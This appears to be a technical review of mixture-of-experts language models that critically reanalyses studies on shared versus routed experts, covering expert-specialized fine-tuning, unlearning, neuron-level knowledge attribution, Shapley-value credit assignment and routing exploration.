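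The most important comparison for the division between shared and routed parameters varied which parts of the model were trained. In the table, "Relevant" means the routed experts that ESFT-Token selected.

| Routed experts trained | Shared experts trained | Attention, routers, embeddings trained | Parameters trained | Target tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0 | 33.6 | 62.4 |
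| None | Yes | No | 0.45B | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| None | Yes | Yes | 1.3B | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Relevant | No | No | 1.4B | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Relevant | Yes | No | 1.85B | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Relevant | Yes | Yes | 2.7B | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| All | Yes | Yes | 15.7B | 51.0 | 58.8 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that training should prioritize the relevant routed experts, since every setting that trained them selectively had a higher average of target and general scores than the settings that did not. The margin is small, with the selective settings averaging at least 55.3 and the others at most 54.9. They also concluded that training shared parameters causes more forgetting.

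The number of parameters trained could explain the ranking in the table at least as well. Settings that trained more parameters always scored higher on the target tasks. Training only the two shared experts in each layer gained 13.8 points on these tasks, which is 87 percent of the gain from training the relevant routed experts, with a third as many parameters. No setting trained equal numbers of shared and routed parameters, so the results can't rule out that size alone explains the ranking.

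Much of the remaining difference comes from Cherokee translation, where training the relevant routed experts scored 36.2 and training the shared experts scored 26.0. Without that task, the averages are 51.3 for the routed experts and 50.4 for the shared experts. Training the routed experts also did better on legal judgments and one of the two code benchmarks, while training the shared experts did better on summaries.

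The evidence on forgetting is even weaker. Training only the shared experts lowered the general score by 1.2 points, and training only the relevant routed experts lowered it by 0.9. Training both lowered it by 0.8 more than training the relevant routed experts alone, but nearly all of that further drop came from HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which results varied widely across training tasks. The drop to 58.8 under full fine-tuning is clearer, but full fine-tuning also trains all the routed experts, so the drop cannot be attributed to the shared parameters.

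### Experts chosen at random

To test the relevance scores, Wang and colleagues replaced the selected experts in each layer with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The average fell by 2.8 points for ESFT-Token and 4.4 for ESFT-Gate, and they concluded that the relevance scores matter. But training the random experts still raised the average from 33.6 to 46.6 and 45.8, respectively, so most of the improvement could be achieved without selecting experts for their relevance to the task.

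Cherokee was again the exception. ESFT-Gate scored 35.2 on translation with the relevant experts and 14.8 with random ones, barely above the model's 14.5 before fine-tuning. Translation was among the tasks for which ESFT selected the fewest experts. If a few experts receive most of the Cherokee text, a random set of the same size will receive little of it to train on. This explanation would hold even if the relevant experts had encoded no Cherokee before fine-tuning, and the model's initial score suggests they had encoded very little.

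### Why learning a behavior does not locate its source

Training can put a correction, like any other function of the layer, in the shared or the routed experts. If a layer's output falls short of the desired output by a vector $d$, a shared expert can add $d$, or routed expert $i$ can add $d/g_i$ before its output is multiplied by the gate value $g_i$. An expert must therefore run on the right tokens and be able to compute from its input when the correction is needed, but it need not have contributed to the behavior before training.

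Four of the six tasks are poor tests of that separate question for another reason. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 16.8 on commands and 17.1 on legal judgments, so most of the behavior that ESFT produced did not exist in any expert beforehand. Wang and colleagues included mathematics and code because the model already had some ability there. No method improved both code benchmarks, so code offers little improvement to trace to particular experts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training the relevant experts raised the score from 55.9 to 66.0, compared with 64.5 for the shared experts and 62.3 for random ones. Where the model already had some ability, the choice of experts therefore made only a modest difference.

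The relevance scores are computed from routing, so they cannot show how relevant the shared experts are to a task. The shared experts have a constant gate value of one. If they were scored too, they would reach ESFT's cut-off by themselves on every task, and the rule would select no routed experts.

### Binding experts into groups

Wang and colleagues also asked whether ESFT depends on small experts. No two models differed only in the size of their experts, so they imitated larger experts by binding the routed experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite into groups of two or four. They counted how often each pair of experts appeared together among a token's six selections, and used these counts to find experts with similar patterns of co-occurrence. A greedy search picked the most similar group, then repeated this with the remaining experts. The members of a group shared their average affinity, so the router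 selected or rejected them together. It always selected an eighth of the experts.

Performance on mathematics, the only domain tested, fell as the groups grew. The drop was larger for ESFT than for full fine-tuning, and ESFT also had to train more experts. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that selective training relies on fine-grained segmentation.

The increase in trained experts follows almost directly from the design, because if one expert in a group of four is relevant to mathematics, ESFT must now train the other three as well. Small experts have the advantage of letting a developer change a narrower set of parameters. The result does not show that each small expert has a single or recognizable function.

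The greater loss of performance is harder to interpret. Splitting an expert leaves a layer's output unchanged as long as the pieces share a gate value, but binding trained experts changes the output, because they have learned to work with separate gate values. Binding therefore damages the model before fine-tuning begins. Full fine-tuning can repair the damage anywhere in the model, including in the routers, whereas ESFT has to leave most of it in place. A model trained with large experts from the start might suit ESFT better than this model with bound experts did.

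Shared experts may also affect how narrowly one can select experts for a task. In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) measured what fraction of selections went to the most used quarter of the routed experts. It was 53 percent in OLMoE, which has no shared experts, 43 percent in DeepSeekMoE 16B, and 37 percent in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has the largest shared part of the three. Manzoni suggests that shared experts absorb general work, so the routed experts differ less in how often they run. The models also differ in training and routers, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

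### Unlearning with routed and shared experts

The most direct later comparison is *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used the same model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for unlearning, or training a model to lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. *SEUF* targeted hazardous knowledge with gradient ascent, which adjusts parameters to make the model worse at predicting the text it should forget. It scored experts as ESFT-Gate does, trained only the highest-scoring ones and their routers, and added a penalty to keep the routers selecting them.

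Zhuang and colleagues compared several choices of experts to update, each at the point where accuracy on the hazardous questions had fallen from 0.38 to about 0.25. General accuracy started at about 0.55. It fell to 0.51 when they updated a single routed expert in the whole model, to 0.47 with six routed experts from one layer, and to 0.36 with the single routed expert plus four shared ones. They attribute the largest drop to the common knowledge in shared experts and the wide range of tokens those experts affect.

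That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has a flaw. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has only two shared experts per layer, so four of them must come from at least two layers. Updating routed experts in different layers lowered general accuracy even further, to 0.29 with three experts and 0.26 with six. The spread over layers could therefore account for some or all of the damage, and Zhuang and colleagues did not update the shared experts alone. The training objective probably also helps explain the contrast with ESFT, where training all the shared experts reduced general ability only slightly. Gradient ascent increases the loss and can keep pushing an expert's output further from anything useful.

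Randomly chosen experts did surprisingly well here too. Applying another unlearning method to a random expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 0.27, slightly below the 0.29 with the highest-scoring expert, but it reduced general accuracy somewhat more. The scores mattered much more in Qwen1.5-MoE, where accuracy on the hazardous questions was 0.35 with the random expert and 0.25 with the highest-scoring one.

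Zhuang and colleagues also found that routers selected different experts during ordinary unlearning, even when the routers were frozen, because training an expert changes the input to later routers. The same could happen under ESFT. Part of an improvement may then come from frozen experts that receive different tokens, which makes it still harder to attribute the gain to the updated experts.

### Fine-tuning studies of 2026

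Newer studies disagree on whether training a selected subset is enough. Manzoni applied LoRA to the most used quarter of routed experts in OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE and came within one point of applying it to all of them, while random selection was about 2.5 points worse. But every run also trained attention, the routers and any shared experts, so the results don't show that training the selected experts alone is enough. In a model that handles images and text, *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found that training only the selected experts worked less well, and that also training the router added 11.2 points on mathematics.

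*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on mathematics and on the command data from the ESFT experiments. Small LoRA updates to all routed experts averaged 68.5 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for larger updates to a few experts chosen by their routing on the task.

One of their methods resembles adding a new shared expert, though they did not train the models' own shared experts. It places a small trainable branch, which processes every token, beside the whole expert layer. The branch averaged 68.4 percent, practically the same as updating all the routed experts. It lowered scores on both general benchmarks, while the updates inside the routed experts raised one by 0.8 points and lowered the other by 1.4.

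## Qwen1.5-MoE: recalling facts with the shared expert, the routed experts, or both

In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured what experts already contribute to a model, which fine-tuning does not show. They gave Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" and checked how well it completed them with only some of its experts running. From the results they proposed a division of labor called "basic-refinement", in which shared experts do general work, such as recognizing Canada as a country, and routed experts add the domain-specific attribute, in this case Ottawa.

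The paper's main table gives scores for the shared expert alone, the highest-ranked routed experts alone, and both together, so we can calculate the interaction between them. This interaction accounts for nearly the whole effect, which leaves little basis for dividing the effect between the shared expert and the routed experts.

### Scoring neurons by how far they raise the answer

Li and colleagues score single neurons. A neuron in a routed expert writes a vector $v$, which the layer multiplies by the expert's gate value $g$. With $u$ for the residual stream after attention and $a$ for the correct answer, the neuron's score is

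$$I=\log p(a\mid u+g\,v)-\log p(a\mid u).$$

A neuron's score is the increase in the answer's log probability when the neuron's weighted output is added to the residual stream. The probabilities before and after the addition both come from converting the residual stream vector at that layer directly into next-token scores, skipping any later layers.

This method is close to direct logit attribution but also takes rival answers into account. A neuron that raises the logit of "Ottawa" but raises that of "Toronto" more can get a negative score. One disadvantage is that the scores are not additive. Suppose the answer has a probability of 1 percent and each of two neurons adds 3 to its logit. Either neuron alone raises the probability to 17 percent, for a score of 2.83. Together they raise it to 80 percent, for a score of 4.39, although their separate scores sum to 5.65.

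Like direct logit attribution, the method omits indirect effects, so a neuron that marks Canada as a country for a later layer to use would get a low score. The score is therefore poorly suited to detecting entity recognition, which is the role of shared experts under basic-refinement.

Li and colleagues also add up the gains in each model's feed-forward layers and divide by the number of layers. They report that mixture-of-experts models gain more per layer than dense ones, by 31 percent in the published abstract and 37 percent in an earlier version. Shared experts do not explain the advantage, since OLMoE, which has none, gains about as much per layer (0.311) as Qwen1.5-MoE (0.307).

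### Recall with some of the experts switched off

The prompts cover twelve kinds of relation, including capitals, languages, antonyms and the colors of fruit. Li and colleagues measure recall in two ways. HIT@10 is the proportion of prompts for which the correct answer is among the model's ten most probable next tokens. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank, so an answer in first place counts 1 and an answer in tenth place counts 0.1. Moving the correct answer from tenth place to first therefore raises MRR but leaves HIT@10 unchanged.

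The table below gives their results for Qwen1.5-MoE, which normally runs its shared expert and four routed experts. The second column, calculated from the experts' sizes, gives the fraction of the usual expert computation that remains.

| Experts running | Portion of usual computation | HIT@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked routed only | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Two highest-ranked routed only | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
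| Shared only | 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shared and second-ranked routed | 5/8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shared and first-ranked routed | 5/8 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Shared and two highest-ranked routed | 3/4 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Shared and four highest-ranked routed (normal) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The first-ranked expert is not one particular network, since the ranking differs by layer and token.

Qwen1.5-MoE recalls almost no facts when only its shared expert or only its routed experts are running. Adding the first-ranked routed expert to the shared one restores nearly all of the recall. Adding the second-ranked expert instead restores almost none, although it is the same size, so the amount of computation cannot explain the difference. Results from other models confirm this. Mixtral, which has no shared experts, kept a HIT@10 of 0.86 with one of its usual two experts running. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0.03 with only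 its shared expert, which is also half of its usual computation. OLMoE reached 0.15 to 0.19 with one of its eight experts and 0.81 with three.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, also seems to need only a small routed part. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) reports that it maintained its capacity with as few as 2 percent of its active routed parameters, as long as every neuron in the shared expert stayed active. But a small routed part can still be indispensable, as the first-ranked expert is in Qwen1.5-MoE.

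### Dividing the score between two parts

We can treat the shared expert ($S$) and the first-ranked routed experts ($R$) as two players in a cooperative game, where the value $v$ of any combination is its HIT@10. From the table, $v(S)=0.03$, $v(R)=0$ and $v(S,R)=0.82$. Li and colleagues do not report a run of Qwen1.5-MoE with no experts, but Mixtral scored 0.00 without any, so we can assume $v(\varnothing)=0$.

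Ablation starts with both the shared expert and the routed experts in place. Removing the shared expert lowers the score by $0.82-0=0.82$, and removing the routed experts lowers it by $0.82-0.03=0.79$. These losses add up to 1.61, almost twice the score with both in place, so they cannot be shares of that score.

The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, does produce shares that add up. It averages what a player contributes over every order in which the players could join. If the shared expert joins first, it contributes 0.03 and the routed experts then contribute 0.79. If the routed experts join first, they contribute nothing and the shared expert then contributes 0.82. The averages are

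$$\phi_S=\frac{0.03+0.82}{2}=0.425,\qquad \phi_R=\frac{0.79+0}{2}=0.395.$$

They sum to 0.82, so one could report that the shared expert accounts for 52 percent of recall and the routed experts for 48 percent. But the interaction shows where these percentages come from:

$$v(S,R)-v(S)-v(R)+v(\varnothing)=0.82-0.03-0+0=0.79.$$

The interaction is 96 percent of the total, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each player. That rule is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the players, but it is also what makes the split nearly even. Any two parts that are useless alone and work well together would get about equal shares, even if one were a single neuron and the other the rest of the model. The shared expert would get 100 percent of the credit for recall if the whole interaction were assigned to it, and 4 percent if the interaction were assigned to the routed experts. The table gives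 no reason to prefer any of these divisions. The results for MRR are similar, with shares of 0.30 and 0.29 and an interaction of 0.58.

The Shapley value can identify a part that contributes little in any combination, even though it cannot meaningfully divide the credit between two parts that depend on each other. If we add the second-ranked routed expert as a third player and assume that it scores zero alone, the shared expert receives 0.430, the first-ranked expert 0.395 and the second-ranked expert 0.005.

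Each additional player doubles the number of combinations. *SHAPE* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which routed experts to delete, notes that researchers have to approximate these values in large models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated them for all 256 experts of Mixtral. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14 percent, while removing the 40 with the highest values reduced it to zero.

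### A threshold can create an interaction

The interaction of 0.79 was calculated from HIT@10, and a different measure might give a much smaller one. Suppose an answer enters the top ten once its logit has risen by 8, and the shared and routed experts each raise it by 5. Each part alone scores zero and together they score one, so HIT@10 would attribute the whole effect to interaction, even though the two parts contribute equally to the logit and their contributions add up.

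MRR has a similar problem, because an answer that rises from place 10,000 to place 100 gains less than 0.01. The logits or log probabilities of the correct answers under the same four conditions would show whether the parts also interact strongly on a finer scale. Li and colleagues report only the two rank-based measures for these ablations. Their figures show that successful recall needs both parts, but not whether the parts' effects on the answer's logit could be divided.

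### Basic work and refinement

The ablations fit basic-refinement, but they would fit the opposite arrangement equally well. If the routed experts recognized Canada as a country and the shared expert supplied Ottawa, the model would again need both. The scores of 0.03 and 0 are too close to distinguish the two arrangements. A better test would compare a task that only requires recognizing an entity with one that requires recalling an attribute. If the shared expert does the basic work, the model should pass the recognition task with only the shared expert but fail the recall task.

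Replacing the first-ranked expert with the second-ranked one gives some support to the refinement part of the claim. If the routed experts only added capacity, either one should help. But the second-ranked expert also has a smaller gate value, which could explain the difference. Qwen1.5-MoE doesn't rescale the gate values of selected experts to sum to one, so an expert that runs alone keeps its small weight unless the researcher changes it. Running the second-ranked expert at the first one's gate value would help show whether the difference comes from what the expert computes or from its weight.

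The neuron scores support the claim even less. The shared expert contains about 75 of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE and about 62 percent of the top 300. Its neurons are overrepresented, since it supplies only half of the neurons that run on a token. Because the score measures how directly a neuron promotes the correct answer, these results suggest that the shared expert contributes much to producing "Ottawa", a role that basic-refinement assigns to the routed experts.

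Li and colleagues also found that the most important shared neurons differ between relations. The sets for capitals and languages typically overlap by less than 5 percent, although both kinds of prompt name a country that the model has to recognize. Li and colleagues conclude that the shared experts' role is "task-specific", which is hard to reconcile with their description of the same experts as generalists. Neurons that recognize countries might still exist and score low because their effects are indirect, but in that case the scores would not be evidence that they exist.

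Some routed experts also appear to do general work. Expert 59 in layer 20 is among the five most important routed experts for capitals, languages and birthplaces. Li and colleagues describe it as a generalist that identifies Canada as a geographic entity, which is the role they assign to the shared expert in their framework. When they suppressed an attention head in the preceding layer, MRR fell by 29 percent. Forcing expert 59 to run brought MRR to 85 percent of its original level. This is good evidence that the expert matters for recall, but it does not show whether the expert recognizes the country or supplies the answer.

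A newer model with a shared expert provides stronger evidence that particular routed experts are necessary for particular facts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, they looked for routed experts with larger gate values in the languages where the model answered correctly, after excluding experts that run on many questions. They tested GLM-4.5-Air, which has a shared expert, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has none. When they switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 routed experts, the models failed on more than 40 percent of the questions. The shared expert kept running in GLM-4.5-Air, and the router replaced the missing experts with others, so this disturbs the model much less than removing a whole part. But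 the method compares routing, so it cannot show what the shared expert stores about the same facts. It also applies only to facts that the model recalls unreliably.

### Other reasons for a score near zero

The scores near zero, like the rise in Pile loss to 2.414 in DeepSeekMoE 2B, may partly reflect disruption of the later layers and not only missing facts. HIT@10 does not distinguish a model that no longer connects Canada with Ottawa from one that no longer produces sensible text. Testing the reduced versions of Qwen1.5-MoE on ordinary text would help separate these cases, since a model that had lost only specific facts should still predict most of that text well.

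*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that removing very few experts can cause such broad damage. In several models, one to three routed experts in early layers, called "super experts", write extremely large values into the residual stream. Later attention heads rely on these values to direct surplus attention to attention sinks, a few tokens with little content. Removing two super experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its average score on nine tests from 60.3 to 43.9, while removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference.

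A super expert could produce the pattern in Qwen1.5-MoE's scores. If the router ranks it first for the tokens that become attention sinks, it would run in the setting with the shared and first-ranked experts (0.82), but not with the shared expert alone (0.03) or with the second-ranked expert (0.04). Su and colleagues describe super experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, so their presence in Qwen1.5-MoE is a conjecture. They are also unlikely to explain the whole drop, because removing them from DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge only from 55.0 to 41.8.

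The same mechanism makes Shapley values harder to interpret. Dixit and colleagues found that one expert in an early layer of Mixtral contributed heavily to arithmetic, language identification and the recall of capitals. This appears to be expert 3 in layer 1, which Su and colleagues identify as Mixtral's only super expert. If so, its high Shapley value probably has more to do with a mechanism that every task needs than with stored knowledge of capitals.

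### Blocking ten routed experts

Li and colleagues also blocked individual routed experts. For each relation, they found the 100 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the routed experts across the whole model by how many of these neurons they contain, and blocked the top one, five or ten. On capitals, blocking ten lowered the MRR of Qwen1.5-MoE from 0.71 to 0.40, or about 43 percent. In the abstract, they contrast this with a 76 percent fall in OLMoE and attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's greater robustness to its depth and its shared expert.

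The figure of 76 percent appears to be a mistake. In the detailed results, OLMoE's MRR on capitals falls from 1.00 to 0.76, a fall of 24 percent. Its largest fall on any relation is 46 percent, for fruit colors. OLMoE is therefore the more robust model on capitals, the relation the abstract uses for Qwen1.5-MoE.

The averages below cover all twelve relations and follow from the full results of Li and colleagues.

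| Model | Layers | Shared expert | Average MRR, none blocked | Average MRR, ten blocked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | Yes | 0.66 | 0.61 | 7% |
| OLMoE | 16 | No | 0.68 | 0.51 | 25% |
| Mixtral | 32 | No | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5% |

OLMoE is more fragile on average, so the general comparison holds despite the error. It is less certain that the shared expert explains the difference. Mixtral has no shared expert and loses even less than Qwen1.5-MoE, although ten experts are 4 percent of its total and less than 1 percent of the total in each of the other two models. Li and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts are less specialized, because the router selects each of them more often and they may all have started as copies of the same dense network. Depth could also explain the order, since the models with more layers lose less. The three models also differ in expert size,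 training data and the number of experts selected, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a shared expert.

The procedure also favors Qwen1.5-MoE. Only about a quarter of its 100 most important neurons are in routed experts, so blocking those experts leaves at least three quarters of them running. In OLMoE, all the important neurons are in routed experts and can be blocked. A shared expert provides redundancy in the sense that the test cannot remove it, but this doesn't show that it can replace a lost routed expert.

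### The size, gate and origin of the shared expert

Descriptions of Qwen1.5-MoE often count four shared experts per layer. *Why is there only one shared expert in the code?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, quotes code with a single shared network of 5,632 neurons. This is four times the 1,408 neurons in a routed expert, which explains the count. The shared expert therefore does as much computation as the four selected routed experts combined.

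The ablations are unequal because the shared expert alone keeps half of the usual expert computation, while one or two routed experts alone keep an eighth or a quarter. Li and colleagues did not report a run with all four routed experts and no shared one. Recall might be zero there too, but the table shows only that one or two routed experts fail without the shared expert.

The shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE has its own gate, unlike DeepSeek's, so its output can be weighted differently for, say, the name of a country than for the word "the". The relative contributions of shared and routed experts therefore cannot be compared directly between the two designs.

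The model's origin may matter most. The documentation of the software library PaddleNLP describes Qwen1.5-MoE as "upcycled" from Qwen-1.8B, meaning that its developers converted that trained dense model and continued training. In *How to transform the existing 1.8B into Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B?*, the user wnma3mz asked how the conversion worked and pointed out that the dense model's feed-forward networks have 5,504 neurons. The shared expert is only slightly larger, so it may have inherited most of a complete network. Its importance for recall would then partly reflect how the developers distributed the old neurons. Alibaba's reply deferred the explanation to a later report, so this remains a guess. OLMoE was not converted from a dense model, which is another difference between the models in the blocking experiment.

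### How attribution develops during pre-training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, applied the same kind of neuron score throughout pre-training to compare OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. In each saved version of each model, they found the highest-scoring 1 percent of feed-forward neurons. They then measured the overlap with the next version's top 1 percent by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

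In OLMoE the overlap rose to 27 percent after 70,000 training steps, dropped to 17 percent by 200,000 and reached 44 percent by the end, at 1.2 million. In OLMo it peaked at 10 percent and fell to 5 percent by 600,000 steps. The distribution of importance over OLMoE's layers also settled within the first 100,000 steps. An attribution made on one version of OLMoE is therefore more likely to hold for the next.

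Wang and colleagues also report that 1 percent of neurons received 49 percent of the increases in importance in OLMoE, compared with 26 percent in OLMo. They interpret this as steady reinforcement of the same core. But their formula picks the neurons with the largest increases again at each step, so it shows that the increases are concentrated but not that they go to the same neurons. Sparse routing could contribute to the concentration, because only an eighth of OLMoE's expert neurons run on each token.

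Wang and colleagues then masked the most important 1 percent of feed-forward neurons, which lowered HIT@10 by 35 percent in OLMoE and by 96 percent in OLMo. Masking the ten most important attention heads lowered it by 9 percent in OLMoE and by 50 percent in OLMo. They infer that sparse routing spreads knowledge over more components. The result for attention heads is more convincing, because ten heads are 4 percent of those in OLMoE and only 1 percent of those in OLMo. But OLMoE also has half as many layers, and its training text contained more code and mathematics, so routing is not the only possible cause.

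Neither model has a shared expert, so comparing them cannot show when recall starts to depend on both shared and routed experts. Repeating Li and colleagues' ablations on checkpoints of a model with shared experts could show this. An upcycled model would be especially useful, because its dense predecessor could presumably recall many of the same facts with a single feed-forward network in each layer.

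## Models trained with and without shared experts: how far the shared part dominates

Switching off a shared expert in a trained model shows how much that model depends on it, but not how the model would have developed without one. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without shared experts and compared them at several points in training. They concluded that shared experts dominate a layer's output and make it harder for the router to find good combinations of routed experts.

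The measurements show a clear imbalance, although some of it would appear even before training. "Dominate" can mean that the shared experts supply most of a layer's output, or that they account for most of the difference between its outputs for different tokens, and either can be true without the other.

### The matched models

The two models that Li, Ma and colleagues examined most closely have about 498 million parameters, of which each token uses 121 million. Each model has one ordinary layer followed by 12 mixture-of-experts layers. Each of those 12 layers has 66 experts of 352 neurons, and every token passes through 8 of them. In one model, 2 of the 66 experts are shared and the router selects 6 of the other 64. The other model has no shared experts, so its router selects all 8. Both models trained on about 7.6 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and the researchers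 compared them after 20, 50 and 100 percent of training.

The match is close but not exact. The software requires the number of routed experts to divide evenly among the processors, so the model with 66 routed experts ran on three processors and the other on four. This also changed the batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates.

### Removing experts and randomizing the router

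Li, Ma and colleagues first zeroed the output of one expert at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 28 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. At all three checkpoints, removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one, consistent with DeepSeek's 2024 ablation.

Part of this gap comes from how often the experts run. A shared expert processes every token, whereas a routed expert processes 6 in 64 on average, so removing the shared expert affects about 11 times as many tokens. Removing it would therefore raise the loss about 11 times as much even if both kinds of expert mattered equally on the tokens they process. A small effect from removing one routed expert also does not imply that a shared expert dominates. OLMoE has no shared experts, yet when *From Observation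 to Intervention* (2026) removed each token's highest-weighted expert from one layer at a time, the average loss rose by only 0.009 to 0.082, depending on the layer.

Li, Ma and colleagues then replaced the learned router with uniform random selection, again in one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, perplexity rose much less in the model with shared experts than in the one without. They inferred that the shared experts in these layers capture so much of the representation that the choice of routed experts makes little difference.

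However, the intervention is milder in the model with shared experts, because the two shared experts stay in place and only a token's other six are randomized, compared with all eight in the other model. Random selection would also do little harm if the routed experts had learned similar functions, regardless of how much the shared experts contributed. Still, the test directly measures the effect on predictions, so it is good evidence that learned routing matters less in those layers when shared experts are present.

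### Expert variance

The third result concerns how much a layer's output could change if the router selected differently. Write $c$ for the combined output of the shared experts, $r$ for the combined output of the selected routed experts after weighting, and $y=c+r$ for the layer's output without the residual. For a layer with $R$ routed experts, Li, Ma and colleagues define expert variance as

$$\text{ExpertVar}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{e=1}^{R}\frac{\lVert \tilde y_e-y\rVert^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2},\qquad \tilde y_e=c+E_e(u).$$

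Here $\tilde y_e$ is the output the layer would have if expert $e$ were the only routed expert running, with a gate value of one. The measure is the squared distance between this output and the real one, averaged over all routed experts and divided by the squared length of the real output. Averaged over tokens, it was smaller in every layer of the model with shared experts than in the model without them.

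For a related measure, Li, Ma and colleagues drew experts at random, with probabilities given by the router's affinities. Over 256 draws per token, the variance of the output relative to its squared length was about an order of magnitude lower in the model with shared experts. The same trend held when they halved or doubled the noise in the selection.

Expert variance depends on the shared experts in a peculiar way. Subtracting the two outputs gives

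$$\tilde y_e-y=\bigl(c+E_e(u)\bigr)-\bigl(c+r\bigr)=E_e(u)-r,$$

so the shared output cancels from the numerator and remains only in the denominator. Any sufficiently long shared output therefore lowers expert variance, even a constant vector that carries no information about the token.

The effect can be very large. Suppose all experts write mutually orthogonal vectors of length one, and each selected routed expert has a gate value of 0.05. With 66 routed experts and 8 selected, the squared length of the output is $8\times0.05^2=0.02$, and expert variance is about 50. With 2 shared experts and 6 of 64 routed experts selected, the squared length is 2.015 and expert variance is about 0.5. This is a hundredfold drop, although the routed experts differ from one another as much as before and no training has taken place. So the definition alone would produce values close to the lower ones in the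 trained model.

Li, Ma and colleagues also prove that no routing decision can cause a relative change larger than $R$ times the expert variance. But the proof assumes that the gate values sum to one. Their models use the selected experts' affinities without rescaling, and these sum to less than one, so the limit does not strictly apply to the models they measured.

### Supplying an output and explaining its variation

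Whether a component supplies most of an output depends on its size, but how much of the output's variation it explains depends on how it changes from one input to another. In the made-up example below, a layer outputs one number for each of four tokens.

| Token | Shared part | Routed part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | −3 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 14 |

The average square is 101 for the shared part, 9 for the routed part and 110 for the output, so by this measure the shared part supplies 92 percent of the output. The variance across the four tokens is 1 for the shared part, 9 for the routed part and 10 for the output, so the shared part explains only 10 percent of the variation. A later layer can distinguish token 1 from token 2 only by the routed part, because the shared part is 9 for both.

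A shared expert runs on every token, but its output still depends on its input, so it need not supply a constant background. Suppose the shared part in the example were 4 for the first two tokens and 16 for the last two. It would supply 94 percent of the output, hardly more than before, but explain 80 percent of the variation. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared neurons that matter most for recalling capitals are almost entirely different from those that matter most for languages, so that model's shared expert does not treat all inputs alike.

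These percentages add up to 100 only because the two parts vary independently in the example. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}(c+r)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(r)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,r),$$

and the last term, the covariance, belongs to neither part alone. If the shared and routed experts both respond to French text, for example, some of the difference between French and English tokens will fall into this term.

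None of the three results measures variation between tokens. Removing an expert takes away both its average output and the variation in that output. Randomizing the router leaves the shared experts untouched, and expert variance compares different experts on the same token. In kexue.fm's *MoE Tour*, the mathematician Jianlin Su suggests interpreting the shared expert as the mean of the routed experts, which leaves each routed expert to learn only how it differs from that mean. Because the mean is taken over experts, it could still change greatly from one token to the next. A layer that worked this way might have low expert variance even though its shared expert explained most of the variation between tokens.

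### Are training dynamics the cause?

Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the imbalance to asymmetric training dynamics. On their account, the shared experts come to dominate the output of each layer, so exchanging one routed expert for another changes that output little. This makes good selections hard to distinguish from bad ones. Small experts make the problem worse because there are many more combinations to try. Li, Ma and colleagues call this conflict the "exploration dilemma".

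In models without shared experts, random routing does steadily more damage as training proceeds, as one would expect if the router and experts are adapting to each other. In models with shared experts, the damage hardly grows between 20 and 50 percent of training, which suggests that the routed experts specialize more slowly.

They also trained models of four sizes with 6, 8 or 10 active experts, counting the shared ones. With six, the models with shared experts had lower perplexity than those without, but this advantage shrank or disappeared as the number rose. The first two result columns in the table show how much perplexity improved when the number of active experts increased from 6 to 10. The last two show how much it improved with MirrorMoE, their proposed remedy, at 8 active experts. A negative number means perplexity got worse.

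| Total parameters | 6 to 10 experts, none shared | 6 to 10 experts, two shared | MirrorMoE, none shared | MirrorMoE, two shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100M | 2.23 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 3.01 |
| About 500M | 1.32 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| About 620M | 1.08 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| About 2.4B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Models with shared experts gained much less from running more experts than models without them did. This result is the paper's strongest evidence that shared experts change how useful the routed ones are. It is weaker evidence about fine-grained segmentation, because the experts stayed the same size and the models ran more of them per token.

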